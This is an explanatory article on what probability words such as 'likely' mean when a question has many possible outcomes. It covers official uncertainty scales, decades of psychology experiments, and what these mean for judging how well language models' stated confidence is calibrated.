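# What "likely" means when there are many possible outcomes: language models and their users

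## What can "likely" mean when there are more than two possible outcomes?

"Likely", "probably" and "unlikely" are probability words, which express uncertainty without giving a number. Weather forecasters, doctors and intelligence analysts rely on them, and so do language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when a question has no certain answer. Psychologists have studied these words since the 1960s, mostly by asking people which number a word stands for. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports that the answers for "likely" in this earlier research average around 70%.

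That figure suits questions with two outcomes, such as whether it will rain. Many questions that people ask language models have more than two. A rash can have dozens of causes, an exam question may offer ten options, and the price of a new roof could be any of thousands of amounts. For questions like these, "likely" has two readings, and the same sentence can be true on one and false on the other.

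### Ten faults

Suppose a machine has stopped and its operator describes the symptoms to a language model. Exactly one of ten possible faults is responsible. Of every 100 machines that stop this way, 28 have fault A, and each of the other nine faults accounts for 8. The model replies, "It is likely fault A."

On the high-probability reading, "likely" means that the outcome's probability exceeds a fixed level, which people usually put somewhere between 50% and 66%. Fault A has a probability of 28%, so the reply is false. "It is likely not fault A" would be true, because the other nine faults add up to 72%. On the relative reading, "likely" means that the outcome is much more probable than any alternative, whatever its own probability. Fault A is three and a half times as probable as any other fault, so the reply is true.

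An operator who only wants to know where to look first can act on the reply under either reading, because no other fault is a better first guess. But an operator who orders a new part for fault A without opening the machine will waste the money 72 times in 100. To decide whether to order the part, the operator needs to know the probability itself, and "likely" on the relative reading gives little information about it.

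The ten faults and their probabilities form a distribution, which is a list of the possible outcomes with the probability of each. Its mode, the most probable value or category, is fault A. The focal outcome is the one that a statement or question is about. In the model's reply, the focal outcome is also fault A, but if an operator asks "Could it be fault C?", it is fault C. Additivity is the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes covering every case sum to 100%. Here, fault A has a probability of 28% and the other nine faults have 8% each, which adds up to 100%.

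On the high-probability reading, at most one fault can be "likely", because two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot both have probabilities above 50%. In this example, no fault does. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, a listener who takes "likely fault A" to mean 70% has only 30% left for the other nine faults, or a little over 3% each if it is split equally. The true figure is 8% each, so the listener overestimates fault A and underestimates every other fault.

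### Why a yes-or-no question hides the difference

If there are only two outcomes and the focal outcome has probability *p*, the other has probability 1 − *p*. The focal outcome is therefore more probable than the other exactly when *p* is above 50%.

The two readings can still differ. With a threshold of 66%, an outcome at 58% is ahead of its rival without being "likely". But "stands out" arguably requires more than a bare lead. If it requires a lead of two to one, the outcome needs two thirds of the total, or about 67%, which is almost the same as the 66% threshold. An experimenter who asks only yes-or-no questions will therefore struggle to find out which reading people have in mind.

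Further outcomes pull the readings apart. Among *n* outcomes, the leader needs only slightly more than 1/*n*: just over 33% with three outcomes, just over 10% with ten. A large lead does not rescue it either. When the leader is *k* times as probable as each of its equally matched rivals, its probability is

*k* / (*k* + *n* − 1).

If Fault A is 3.5 times as likely as each of its rivals, its probability is 78% with one rival, 64% with two, 47% with four, and 28% with nine, as in the example.

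The high-probability and relative readings of "likely" disagree only when the leading outcome has a probability below 50%. Any outcome above 50% is more probable than every alternative, so it is "likely" on both readings.

The relative reading also has a weakness, because it depends on how the speaker divides up the alternatives. If the only alternative to fault A is "some other fault", fault A is the less probable of the two, at 28% to 72%. If fault A is split into four more specific faults of 7% each, each of them is less probable than any of the other nine faults. The machine and the evidence stay the same while the list changes. A speaker who uses "likely" in the relative sense therefore relies on the listener to have the same list in mind.

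### Amounts

The same contrast appears when the outcomes are values on a scale. "Rain is likely" concerns a yes-or-no event. The US National Weather Service's *Forecast Terms* defines "likely" as a 60% or 70% chance of measurable precipitation, normally within a 12-hour period. "Measurable" means at least a hundredth of an inch (about a quarter of a millimetre).

"5 mm of rain is likely" is about one amount, while "rain is likely" covers every amount above zero. Suppose a forecast in whole millimetres gives 18% to 5 mm, 16% to 4 mm, 14% to 6 mm, 12% to 3 mm, 10% to 7 mm, 5% to no rain, and the remaining 25% to lighter or heavier rain. Some rain is then 95% probable, which passes any threshold for "likely", but the most probable amount, 5 mm, has only an 18% chance. Even that figure depends on the rounding, and would drop to about 2% for 5.0 mm if the forecast used tenths of a millimetre.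 So almost no exact amount is ever likely if "likely" means highly probable, but 5 mm is the obvious candidate if it means more probable than the other amounts.

A speaker can satisfy both readings by widening the claim. In the invented forecast, "4 to 6 mm" has a 48% probability and "3 to 7 mm" has 70%, so the wider range is likely by any common threshold and also contains the peak. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, did something similar in its Sixth Assessment Report. It gave 3°C as its best estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but applied the word "likely" to the range from 2.5 to 4°C rather than to the single value.

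Widening a range makes an estimate less informative, which Teigen and colleagues illustrate with a construction budget. A statement that a project will cost between nothing and 200 million is very probably true but useless for planning. Listeners expect an estimate to be informative as well as safe, so speakers have a reason to prefer a narrow value near the peak. In Teigen and colleagues' experiments, people called such central amounts "likely" even when the amounts had low probabilities.

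### The official scales

Several public bodies have assigned "likely" a range of probabilities. The IPCC's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it at 66% and above. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a workshop in February of that year, still cites the note for the way authors qualify their findings. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive for American intelligence analysts from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives 55 to 80%. A ratification draft of NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures gives 60 to 90%. The most recent of these scales, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), gives roughly 55 to 75%.

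| Scale | "Likely" | Term nearest the middle | Term for an outcome at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastrandrea and colleagues, for the IPCC | 66–100% | "about as likely as not", 33–66% | "unlikely", 0–33% |
| ODNI | 55–80% | "roughly even chance", 45–55% | "unlikely", 20–45% |
| NATO | 60–90% | "even chance", 40–60% | "unlikely", 10–40% |
| UK government | about 55–75% | "realistic possibility", about 40% to just under 50% | "unlikely", about 25–35% |

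The four scales set different limits for "likely". An outcome at 57% is "likely" for an American or British analyst and an "even chance" for a NATO one. The IPCC's "likely" extends to 100%, so it includes "very likely" (90% and above), whereas the other three scales use a stronger term for anything above the "likely" band. But on all four scales, fault A, the best available answer, is "unlikely", and the other nine faults, at 8% each, rank lower still. An analyst who followed any of these scales strictly would describe every possible fault as at best unlikely, while knowing that one of them had stopped the machine.

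That is no more contradictory than saying that each ticket in a raffle will probably lose. But it does show that the scales fit yes-or-no questions. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes the assumption behind such word-to-number tables, that the event either happens or does not, as "common but implicit".

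The middle terms show the assumption. "About as likely as not" compares an outcome with its own negation, so there are only two possibilities and the balance point has to be 50%. "Even chance" is more awkward because, as Teigen and colleagues point out, more than two players can each have an even chance of winning, and then they cannot each have 50%. In ordinary speech, four equally matched runners have even chances, but each has a 25% chance of winning, which is "unlikely" on all four official scales.

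In the IPCC note, Mastrandrea and colleagues add that calling one outcome "likely" implies that all the alternatives are "unlikely". This holds for any number of outcomes, give or take a percentage point, because the probabilities sum to 100%. If there are only two outcomes, we can also infer that one is likely from the fact that the other is unlikely. This reverse inference fails with ten possible faults, because fault A can be unlikely even when every alternative to it is unlikely too.

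Fixed thresholds still suit the purpose these scales were made for. The UK government presents its scale as a measure of how likely it is that a statement is true or that an event occurs. For such judgements, a fixed threshold lets readers compare reports and lets reviewers check afterwards whether "likely" events happened about as often as they should. For questions with many outcomes, the IPCC note recommends that authors give the full distribution or a numerical range instead of words when they have enough information. But the scales have no word for an outcome that has a 28% chance and is clearly more probable than any of the many alternatives. English has "most likely" for this, but speakers often say just "likely".

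### Stated confidence and how often it proves right

An analyst has a table to consult. The user of a chatbot usually sees only the sentence, and has to work out from it how much trust the answer deserves. Researchers call the confidence that a model states in its output, in words or as a number, its verbalized confidence. "It is likely fault A" is an instance, and so is "Fault A, 28%". (The climate and intelligence bodies use "confidence" differently, for the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, and keep it apart from probability.)

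The usual test of stated confidence is calibration, which measures how closely the confidence matches the share of statements that turn out to be true. If a model attaches "70%" to a thousand answers and about 700 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. To test a word such as "likely" this way, someone must first decide which number it stands for.

In the ten-fault case, the result depends on that decision. If a model answers a thousand questions with this distribution, each time naming the leading fault and calling it "likely", it will be right about 280 times. A researcher who scores "likely" as 70% will report severe overconfidence, while one who reads the word in its relative sense will find nothing wrong, because the model claimed only that the fault was the leading one and was correct every time. If the model had written "28%" instead of "likely", both researchers would have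 judged it well calibrated.

How language models use "likely" and how their users understand it are therefore separate questions that need separate evidence. A model might call one of many outcomes "likely" only when its probability is high, or whenever it is more probable than any other, and users might understand the word either way. If a model uses "likely" for the most probable outcome, even when its probability is low, and the user takes the word to mean 70%, the user will trust the answer far too much. If the model uses the word only for high probabilities and the user takes it to mean "best guess", the user will keep checking alternatives that could reasonably be set aside.

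## How do researchers measure the meaning of a probability word?

Most of the existing numbers for scoring how a model uses "likely" come from the translation task, in which people read a probability word and give the percentage they think it stands for. For example, Willems, Albers and Smeets (*Variability in the interpretation of probability phrases used in Dutch news articles*) gave Dutch readers sentences such as "It is likely that this hotel is fully booked" and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the hotel was full.

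### Words into numbers

*Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967) reports answers from 188 people on 41 words and phrases. According to Willems and colleagues, "likely" had a mean of 72% and a median of 75%, and "unlikely" had a mean of 18% and a median of 16%. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, 1989) found that people treat "probable" as a synonym of "likely". In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of the answers ran from 65% to 75% for "likely" and from 60% to 75% for "probable".

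Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. Although the questions differed in format and context, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies. The averages for "probable", for example, ranged from 62% to 80%. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" is 70%, "very likely" is about 85%.

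The exception was "possible", which some people take literally, as anything from just above 0% to just below 100%, while others reserve it for things that are barely possible. When they have to give one number, people split between answers near zero and answers near 50%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) takes an average of about 37% for "possible" from Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis. That average falls between the two groups, so it describes neither of them well.

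In Lichtenstein and Newman's data, the mean probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 90%, rather than 100%. If "rain is likely" means a 72% chance of rain, then a dry day has a 28% chance, but a listener who hears "a dry day is unlikely" will think of 18%. So replacing these words with their mean probabilities can give a total other than 100%, even when there are only two outcomes.

Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in their review *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, describe a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom in which political forecasters translated 14 expressions twice, first in isolation and then within paragraphs from their organisation's reports. For most expressions, the forecasters disagreed more when they saw them in context. Beyth-Marom suggested that they might have been adding their own judgement of the events to the meaning of the words. If so, a translation in context measures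 a mixture of the two.

### Curves instead of single numbers

A person who translates "likely" as 70% may be just as willing to call a 65% or an 80% chance likely. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) represents this vagueness with a membership function for each person and word, which is a curve showing how well the word describes each probability from 0 to 1. The curve is at 0 where the word does not fit the probability at all and at 1 where it fits completely.

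In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) used the same procedure with 20 graduate students. A screen showed a word above two spinners, circles with a yellow and a red sector. The yellow share was the probability that an imaginary pointer would land on yellow, so the students never saw a number. They moved an arrow towards the spinner that the word described better, and the distance they moved it showed how much better. Each word came with six spinners, which make 15 pairs.

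The researchers convert each answer to a score between −1 and 1. The score is 0 if the word fits both spinners equally well, and 1 if the answer is at the end of the line that favors the first spinner. They then average each spinner's scores against all the spinners, counting 0 for the comparison with itself. Finally, they rescale the averages so that none is negative and the highest is 1. The table shows these steps for "likely", using illustrative numbers for four spinners and one imaginary person.

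| Yellow share | Against 30% | Against 50% | Against 70% | Against 90% | Average | Membership in "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Here, adding 0.5 to each average is enough to put the lowest at 0 and the highest at 1. The curve peaks at 70%, which is this person's best example of "likely". It is also wide, because 50% and 90% fit to some degree. To sum up such a curve in one number, Budescu and Wallsten weight each probability by its membership value:

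(50 × 0.4 + 70 × 1 + 90 × 0.6) / (0.4 + 1 + 0.6) = 72%.

The 0 for the 30% spinner means only that it was the worst fit of the four on offer, because this scaling method measures just the differences between spinners. A 10% spinner might have fitted even worse.

Overlap with other words matters because speakers choose between words. Suppose the same person's curve for "possible" is 1 at 50% and 0.7 at 70%. Both words then fit both probabilities to some extent, but "possible" describes 50% better and "likely" describes 70% better. Budescu and Wallsten tested this idea in a betting experiment in which one person described a chance in words and another used the description to place a bid. In about half the cases, the word fit the intended probability perfectly on the bidder's own curves, or at least better than any competing word. Budescu and Wallsten consider this remarkable given how many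 different words people used.

Rapoport and colleagues found that the curves were fairly stable from one session to the next, usually a day or two later, with an average correlation of 0.86. Their shapes varied more. Each of the 20 students judged either "likely" or "probable" by two procedures, and of the 40 resulting curves, 20 rose to a peak and fell again, while 17 kept rising up to 95%, the highest probability offered. A nearly certain event is an excellent example of a likely one for a person with a rising curve, but too probable for the word for a person with a peaked curve. The official scales also differ on this, with only the IPCC's "likely" extending to 100%.

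### What shifts the reading

The number people attach to a probability word depends partly on the base rate of the event it describes, which is how common the event is in general. Budescu and Wallsten report a 1986 experiment in which people gave a higher number for "probable" when it described snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. The effect averaged more than 11 percentage points across nine words, and it was stronger for words such as "likely" and "possible" than for words such as "improbable".

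Professionals with an official definition of a probability word still interpreted it differently depending on the event. American weather forecasters could use "chance" only for a 30 to 50% probability of rain. In medical examples, they took the word to mean 39% on average when it described a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, but 18% when it described life-threatening effects of a flu shot.

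Base rates matter for questions with many outcomes because each of ten possible faults has a lower base rate, on average, than each of two. A user who hears "it is likely fault A" may therefore think of a number below 70% simply because any particular fault seemed improbable to begin with, even if the user still understands "likely" as a claim about high probability.

The evidence on severity is less consistent. Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that people read higher probabilities into words about medical events with more serious consequences. But serious illnesses tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the effect of severity is hard to separate from that of the base rate. Budescu and Wallsten cite one study in which people gave some expressions lower probabilities as severity rose, and another in which cancer patients read the words the same way for death and for illness. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*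 (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later comparison in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. The paper connects this with politeness, since speakers soften bad news and listeners correct for it.

People also differ a great deal in how they use and understand probability words. In one experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 20 people came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities. Willems and colleagues found that even statisticians disagreed about what the words mean. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski found wide differences in an online quiz, which had more than 5,000 participants according to Thimons (2026) in *Tidy Tuesday*. Listeners also tend to interpret a word as closer to 50% than the speaker intended.

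The probability people attach to a word can also change when the word is translated. Willems and colleagues cite comparisons of English with French, German and Chinese, which all found different averages for corresponding words. In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) tested 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. The participants coloured tiles in a grid to match an expression, and chose expressions for grids already coloured. They found no one-to-one match between the expressions in different languages. For a grid showing a 40% chance, the Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 expressions and the Mandarin speakers only 7.

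Some of these differences may come from the choice of translations. The list paired English "likely" with French "possible" and German "möglich", which both usually mean "possible". A gap between "likely" and "möglich" is therefore weak evidence that German speakers think about likelihood differently. It more strongly supports the view that a table of numbers for English words needs retesting before anyone uses it in another language.

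### One event at a time

With both methods, researchers usually ask about a single event that either happens or doesn't. For example, the hotel is full or not, and the pointer lands on yellow or red. The game in Rakotondravony and colleagues' experiment also had two outcomes, a winning orange tile and a losing grey one.

A membership function has a single input, the probability *p* of the focal outcome, so it gives fault A, at 28%, the same value whether the remaining 72% belongs to one rival or is split among nine rivals with 8% each. On the relative reading, fault A is "likely" only in the second case. To represent that reading, the function would also need the rivals' probabilities as inputs.

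The choice of spinners can limit the test further. For "likely", Rapoport and colleagues offered only probabilities from 50% to 95%, a range based on Wallsten and colleagues' earlier results, so no participant could say that the word suited an outcome at 28%. The agreement on roughly 70% is therefore good evidence about yes-or-no events, but it doesn't show which of the two readings is correct.

The meaning of a probability word can, however, change with the number of possible outcomes. Budescu and Wallsten report that Tsao and Wallsten (1994) ran experiments to draw membership functions for situations with two and four possible outcomes. The curve for "even chance" tended to peak at 50% with two outcomes and at 25% with four. Words for high probabilities also fitted lower probabilities better with four outcomes than with two, at least up to about 60%. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that people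 judge a probability against a neutral point of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of outcomes.

With ten faults, the neutral point would be 10%, and fault A's 28% would be well above it. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments had at most four outcomes. A neutral point of 1/*n* also differs from the relative reading, because it depends on how many other outcomes there are, not on how probable each one is. With ten outcomes, one at 28% is above the neutral point even if another is at 60%.

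Teigen found in 1988 that Norwegians used high-probability terms for an outcome as readily when there were many alternatives as when there were few. He took this as a sign that people overestimate probabilities more as the number of alternatives grows. Budescu and Wallsten thought it more plausible that the meaning of the words shifts with the neutral point. Researchers cannot tell from word choice alone which explanation is right, because someone who calls a 20% outcome "likely" may believe its probability is higher than 20% or may use the word for probabilities that low.

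Researchers studying language models have mostly used the translation task. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models for a single whole number for each of 11 expressions. Their instructions define 50 as "equally likely to happen or not", so the scale assumes two outcomes. They asked each model each question ten times. The spread of the ten answers shows how much a model's translation varies, not how well "likely" describes 60% compared with 80%, which a membership function would show. Nobody appears to have published membership functions for a language model with two outcomes and then with more, as Tsao and Wallsten did for people.

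Researchers also use the numbers people assign to probability words to evaluate language models. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 publications on how models express confidence. To check whether a model's words are calibrated, researchers convert them into numbers, using either their own rules or human ratings from studies such as Lichtenstein and Newman's and Beyth-Marom's. If they use human ratings when the model is choosing among ten answers, they score its "likely" with a number that people gave for events that either happen or do not.

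### Turning the question round

In a which-outcome task, people see a range of outcomes and choose one that fits a probability word. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, use a laptop battery to show how this differs from a translation task. In the translation task, people read that it is possible that the battery will last 2 hours and estimate the probability that it will. In the which-outcome task, they see a chart of how long a sample of batteries lasted and complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours."

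Participants choose an outcome while looking at a chart that shows the alternatives. The researcher then reads the probability of that outcome off the chart, so participants never have to give a number themselves. The results can differ sharply from those of translation tasks. When people translate "possible" into a number, they put it at around 50%, but when they use the chart, they choose durations that only 5 to 10% of the batteries reached.

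The two readings of "likely" predict different answers when people see a distribution of costs and have to name a likely range. On the high-probability reading, they should choose a range wide enough to cover at least 50 to 66% of the distribution. On the relative reading, a narrow range around the peak is enough. Researchers can also mark one part of the distribution and ask people whether it is likely. A narrow part at the peak would then count as likely only on the relative reading.

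One weakness of this method is that when no outcome has a probability above 50%, a person who has to complete the sentence may settle for the best one available without thinking that "likely" suits it. Teigen and colleagues raise this objection to their own earlier experiments and address it by letting participants choose a range of any width. Another way to address it is to let people answer "not likely".

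Answers given as amounts can also be ambiguous, because a battery that lasts 3 hours has also lasted 2. When Juanchich and colleagues let people add a qualifier to their answers, roughly three quarters chose "at least" for "certain" and "up to" for "possible". A person who writes "2 hours" may therefore mean 2 hours or more, which is much more probable than the chart's bar for 2 hours alone. Separate categories avoid this problem, since a machine with fault A doesn't necessarily have fault B.

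## Which amounts do people call "likely"?

Teigen and colleagues (2022) avoided the forced answers of which-outcome tasks in two ways, across six studies with 2,228 participants. In the first three studies, people saw a distribution of costs and wrote down a "likely" range of any width. In the other three, they judged whether particular outcomes were likely, and could answer that an outcome was not likely.

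### Drawing a "likely" range

The costs came from a road project in Norway, where large public investments need a full probability distribution of costs. Reports on such projects highlight the median, the amount that the final cost is as likely to exceed as to stay below. They describe it as "expected", "most probable" or sometimes even "likely", although the final cost will almost never match it exactly.

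In Study 1, people from the UK and Ireland saw a bell-shaped curve centred on £110 million. One group completed the sentence "Likely costs will be between … million and … million" as they imagined the project's experts would, then gave the probability they thought the experts would assign to that range. Another group did the same for "most likely costs". On the high-probability reading, "most likely" costs could cover a much narrower range than "likely" costs, but both groups wrote ranges about £45 million wide on average. The probabilities were also similar, at 62% for likely costs and 66% for most likely costs.

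Areas under a smooth curve are hard to judge by eye, so Study 2 divided the distribution into 13 bars, each £10 million wide. The average "likely" range was again £45 million, compared with £38 million for "most likely", but the difference was not statistically significant. Study 3A printed the percentage above every bar, and both averages were about £36 million.

The probabilities people gave depended little on the width of their ranges. In Study 2, the middle bar held about 15% of the distribution, the middle three 42% and the middle five 65%, yet people who chose one, three or five bars all gave around 70% on average. In Study 3A, participants only had to read the answer off the graph or add up a few numbers. Of the 43 people who chose a narrow range in the middle as "likely", ten gave a probability of 15 or 16%, which matched the graph, while more than half gave one above 50%. People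 with wider ranges gave slightly higher estimates in this study, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

Study 3B is an exception. The same 147 people wrote one range for an expert who spoke of "likely" costs and another for an expert who spoke of "most likely" costs. 59% made the "likely" range wider and 20% made it narrower. On average, the "likely" range was £35 million wide and the "most likely" range £24 million. So people can tell the two phrases apart when they see both, but the probabilities they gave still differed by only a few points (57% and 53%).

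These three studies are weaker evidence for the relative reading than they first appear. In Study 2, a £45 million range around the peak holds nearly 60% of the distribution, enough to count as "likely" on the American intelligence scale. And if the two phrases produce equally wide ranges, people may have read "likely" as narrowly as "most likely", or they may have widened "most likely" because the sentence required two endpoints. Teigen and colleagues acknowledge that people who thought of "most likely" as a single point may have found the request for a range puzzling. Stronger evidence comes from the 20% of the "likely" group in Study 2 who could have drawn any range but chose only the middle bar, which had a 15% chance.

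### Judging a range

Study 4a tested this more directly, using the bar graph from Study 2 and four ranges of costs. One group answered "likely" or "not likely" for each range, and a second group gave probabilities instead.

| Costs | Share of the distribution | Answered "likely" | Average probability given by the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below £80 million | 17.3% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| £90–120 million | 42.1% | 94.8% | 56.5% |
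| £100–110 million | 15.0% | 87.5% | 55.0% |
| Above £130 million | 18.0% | 28.1% | 36.7% |

The most common pattern, from 57% of the group, was to call both central ranges "likely" and both tails "not likely". No participant called all four ranges "not likely", which is what the high-probability reading implies, since no range contains half of the distribution.

The result doesn't fit a simple version of the relative reading either. £100–110 million is the least probable of the four ranges. It is the most probable only when compared with other £10 million bars, and then only by a little, since the bars on either side hold about 13.5% each. For amounts, then, "standing out" seems to mean lying at or near the peak, and it doesn't require the large lead that fault A had over the other nine faults.

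In Study 4b, Teigen and colleagues enlarged the tails until each was nearly twice as probable as the middle bar. The participants, 72 first-year psychology students in Norway, chose between "sannsynlig", which covers both "likely" and "probable", and "ikke sannsynlig" ("not probable"). The middle bar was still at 15%, and 75% of the students called it "probable". Each tail held 29%, but 44% called the lower tail "probable" and 72% called the upper tail "probable".

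Teigen and colleagues suspect that the students had heard how often large public projects go over budget. If so, their answers reflect their beliefs about road projects as well as the meaning of "probable". Beyth-Marom similarly suspected that political forecasters' beliefs affected how they translated expressions in context. A quarter of the students called all three ranges probable, although at most one could be on the high-probability reading.

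In Study 5, 369 participants saw a similar graph of either the rise in sea level around Iceland by 2100, in centimetres, or the number of infections with a new COVID-19 variant per 10,000 people. Three ranges together covered every outcome, and participants rated how strongly they agreed that each was likely, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In one version, the central range was a single bar with 15% of the distribution, and the ranges on either side had 42 to 43% each. Participants still rated the central range highest, at 4.2 for sea level and 4.0 for infections, and gave the other two ranges between 3.1 and 3.5. In the other version, the central range had 42% of the distribution and received ratings of 4.5 and 4.2 respectively. Participants therefore agreed more strongly that a range with about 42% was likely when it was in the middle of the graph than when it was at the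 side.

But the gap is smaller here than in Study 4a. Most of the tail ratings were slightly above 3, the midpoint of the scale, so participants were lukewarm about calling the tails likely rather than opposed to it. They can't give a lukewarm answer when they have to choose between "likely" and "not likely". "Not likely" also sounds close to "unlikely", so people might choose "likely" for an outcome they consider a fair prospect. Teigen and colleagues suggest offering other words, such as "possible" and "uncertain", to find out whether people would prefer them for central amounts with low probabilities.

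### Skewed amounts and separate categories

On a symmetrical graph, the middle value is also the most frequent. Study 6 separated the two by using a skewed distribution of exam scores, and also tested categories that have no middle. The 477 participants matched the UK population in gender, age and ethnicity.

Half of them saw how many of 100 students had scored each mark from 1 to 8. The other half saw how many exam questions in a bank of 100 were about each of eight countries. One question would be drawn from the bank. Both versions used the same numbers, and the countries were listed in alphabetical order.

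| Outcome | Probability | "Likely", scores | "Likely", countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent: a score of 7, or the UK | 25% | 65.1% | 89.0% |
| Second most frequent: a score of 6, or Russia | 20% | 72.2% | 78.8% |
| Four infrequent outcomes together: a score of 1 to 4, or Canada, France, Germany or Italy | 25% | 20.4% | 39.6% |

Of these studies, the countries version is the closest to the case of the ten faults. 89% of participants called one of eight separate possibilities "likely" when it had a 25% chance, although the next most probable had a 20% chance. Only 40% called a group of four countries "likely" when their combined chance was also 25%.

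Most participants accepted "likely" for the second most probable outcome, which had a 20% chance, as well as for the most probable one, and 62% accepted it for both a score of 6 and a score of 7. This rules out the reading that a likely outcome must be more probable than every alternative. A better description is that people divide the outcomes into serious candidates and the rest, and call each serious candidate likely.

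The neutral point of 1/*n*, which Budescu and Wallsten proposed, would produce much the same division. With eight countries it is 12.5%. The UK and Russia are well above it, while the four other countries average about 6% each. With the 13 bars of the cost graph, the neutral point is just under 8%. The middle bar has almost twice that, and the bars in the tails of Study 4a average between 4 and 5%. So participants may have looked at how tall the bars were, without adding them up. Teigen and colleagues explain the same answers by how typical an outcome is of the whole distribution. The two accounts are hard to separate with these graphs, because the typical outcomes also had the tallest bars. (A comparison with the strongest single rival, which other researchers have tested with raffles, is a further possibility.)

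Participants in the countries version were more willing to call the UK and the four infrequent countries "likely" than participants in the scores version were to call the matching scores "likely". The researchers had not predicted this and found it hard to explain. They suggest that "drawing" a question from a bank resembled a lottery, in which nothing can be ruled out, while an exam score depends on how well a student has prepared. The four countries also don't form a tail the way four low scores do.

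Mistakes in reading the graphs or adding up frequencies don't account for the pattern. On Study 6's three control questions, 96% of participants correctly read the frequency of a single outcome, 87% gave the right total and 72% correctly added up the four infrequent outcomes. The 311 people who answered all three correctly said "likely" as often as the 166 who made a mistake, for each of the outcomes. In Study 3A, scores on a short test of graph literacy had almost no correlation with the width of people's ranges. Education also made no consistent difference across the studies.

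### "Possible", "certain" and "unlikely"

People use other probability words for different parts of a distribution. Juanchich and colleagues, in the first of their 2013 experiments, showed people charts of battery life, weight loss and shrinking jeans. Between 73% and 77% of people completed "it is possible that …" with the highest value on the chart, and between 76% and 80% completed "it is certain that …" with the lowest, although both values were rare.

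Both choices make sense with the "at least" and "up to" that most people added to their answers. But a listener who hears only "it is certain that the battery will last 1.5 hours" could think it means exactly 1.5 hours.

On a bell-shaped chart, the extreme values are also the rarest, so it's unclear which property leads people to choose them. Juanchich and colleagues therefore tried charts whose bars rose or fell steadily from left to right. For "possible", 89% of answers named the highest value when it was the rarest, and 78% did when it was the most common. For "certain", people similarly kept naming the lowest value. In a further experiment with U-shaped charts, 90% of answers for "possible" named the highest value when it was the most common, but only 54% did when the lowest value was the most common. Frequency had some influence, but position on the scale mattered more. The pattern also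 appeared for an invented object, the "shmulp", with varying numbers of "glomps", so it doesn't depend on the highest value being useful or alarming.

In four scenarios, the outcomes were categories, such as the color of a prize car with a 65% chance of being black, 20% grey, 10% red and 5% white. Across these scenarios, 84% of the answers for "possible" named the most frequent category. People can therefore use both "possible" and "likely" for the most frequent category, whereas for amounts they use "possible" for the maximum and "likely" for the most frequent amount.

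One objection is that no value on these charts was close to certain, so people had to reinterpret the task to answer. Juanchich and colleagues reply that participants could have chosen the most frequent value as the closest match. People did mostly choose middle values when the sentence said "around a 90% chance" instead of expressing certainty. With "around a 50% chance", 92% of answers were in the middle, whereas people had chosen top values for "possible", which they translate as about 50%. The preference for extremes therefore comes largely from using words instead of numbers.

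People use "unlikely" for amounts outside the observed range. When the batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, participants found it most natural to say that 4 hours was unlikely. In translation tasks, however, people equate "unlikely" with a probability of about 20%. A speaker may therefore use the word for something that has never happened, and a listener may expect it to happen one time in five.

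A listener may also make the reverse mistake and dismiss an "unlikely" event that has a real chance of happening. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants on the IPCC's practice of calling low-probability outcomes "unlikely". People inferred less scientific consensus from such negative terms than from positive ones like "a small probability".

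Teigen (2025), in *The two faces of probability*, a lecture given on accepting a lifetime award, describes people choosing the same outcome for two seemingly opposite expressions. A class heard about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked what amount it was "possible" to win, 80% wrote $1,000, and they wrote $1,000 again when asked what amount it was "almost impossible" to win.

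### A double standard

In all these experiments, people were given the word and had to find an outcome for it. In 2023, Juanchich and colleagues let participants choose both, by completing the sentence "It is … that the battery in a Comfor computer will last for … hours". Only about 15% chose an extreme value and most chose the peak, which is evidence against the idea that people naturally talk about extremes. The word they chose most often was "likely". About a quarter of the sentences made no sense and were excluded, but a second experiment with drop-down menus gave similar results. People do tend to choose extremes with "possible", "certain" and "unlikely", but most people don't choose those words when they make a prediction.

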